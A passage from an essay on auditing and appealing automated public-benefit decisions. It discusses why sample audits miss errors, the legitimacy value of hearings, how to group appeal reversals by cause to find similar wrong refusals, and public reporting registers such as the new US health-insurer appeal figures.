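Even if the auditors picked Ruiz's file, they would probably mark the decision as correct, because the file contains a wage record in her name. Only Ruiz knows that she has never worked in a warehouse. An audit that never contacts the people in its sample will miss errors of this kind and underestimate the error rate. The agency could largely fix this by phoning all 400 people, but that would be something like holding 400 small hearings.

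Hearings can also reveal that the rule itself is wrong. If auditors had checked Robodebt's debts against the department's own reading of the law, they would have passed any debt where the averaging was done correctly. The tribunal members whose rulings the department ignored had asked whether averaging was lawful.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people do not accept an authority as rightful just because it is usually correct. This argument would apply even if audits caught everything. People also need to be able to question a decision, have someone impartial review it within a set time, and get an explanation and a remedy that make sense to them. On this view, the agency should give Ruiz a hearing even if it is right 99 percent of the time. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily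 if the authority listens to them, treats them with respect and explains itself.

Claimants' satisfaction is a good reason to keep hearings, but a poor measure of whether they work. A courteous reviewer who never changes anything might leave claimants fairly satisfied. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations win trust by displaying policies and review boards that change little in practice. A satisfaction survey is worth doing, but it can't replace testing reviewers with planted errors.

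An agency needs both legal challenges and random checks, because they find different things. In Arkansas, it took one woman's lawsuit to show that the home-care software had put her in the wrong category. A random check could then have shown how many other people the software had misplaced.

### Learning from the appeals people win

Appeals would do more for accuracy if agencies used each reversal to look for similar errors. To do that, the reviewer has to record why the decision changed. Here is how the 1,800 reversals in the opening example might break down:

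| Why the decision changed | Reversals | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant supplied a missing document | 900 | Ask for it before refusing |
| The wages belonged to someone else | 500 | Suspend the match and recheck every refusal based on it |
| The software used an old income limit | 300 | Correct the limit and recalculate every affected claim |
| The reviewer judged the same facts differently | 100 | Send a sample for blind second review |

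In this example, only 9 percent of wrong refusals lead to a successful appeal, so each reversal represents about 11 wrong refusals. The 500 reversals over other people's wages therefore suggest about 5,600 wrong refusals, although the true number could be quite different if people with that problem are more or less likely than others to appeal. The agency would still have about 5,100 people to find.

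The ICO advises organisations that find serious or frequent mistakes to fix the cause immediately and, if necessary, suspend the system. For software that learns from data, it suggests adding the corrected decisions to the training data. This could help, but people who appeal successfully may be better educated or better advised than those who don't. A model that learns only from their cases may get better at deciding cases like theirs and stay just as bad for everyone else. Corrections from the random sample would help balance this.

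No agency appears to have published evidence that it routinely groups its reversals of automated decisions by cause, reopens similar cases and reports the results, but some agencies have done parts of this. The US Social Security Administration's appeals office charted why cases came back to it and used the results to rewrite its guidance. Michigan's unemployment agency reopened tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but only after audits, lawsuits and political pressure.

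Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether an agency acts on what it learns. A public register could list, for each system, the number of refusals, appeals and reversals, the main causes, the date of each repair and how many other cases the agency reopened. It would not need to name anyone. In the Missouri case, a judge ordered something similar on a small scale, requiring the agency to report average call waits and the share of refusals due to missed interviews.

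A new reporting requirement for US health insurers is the closest thing to a register for a whole sector. Since March 31, 2026, insurers in several public programmes have had to post yearly figures on their websites, including the share of refusals they reversed on appeal and how long decisions took. KFF found the figures hard to locate and compare. Insurers have to give percentages but not the underlying counts, so one that reports reversing 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none. They do not have to say which treatments the appeals concerned or why they reversed refusals.

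CMS, which wrote the rule, is separately testing this year more detailed reports from Medicare Advantage insurers, broken down by plan and type of service. It expects to extend them to all plans in 2027, according to KFF. If CMS publishes the results, a patient whose plan refuses a back operation could see how often the plan refuses that operation and how many of those refusals it later reverses.
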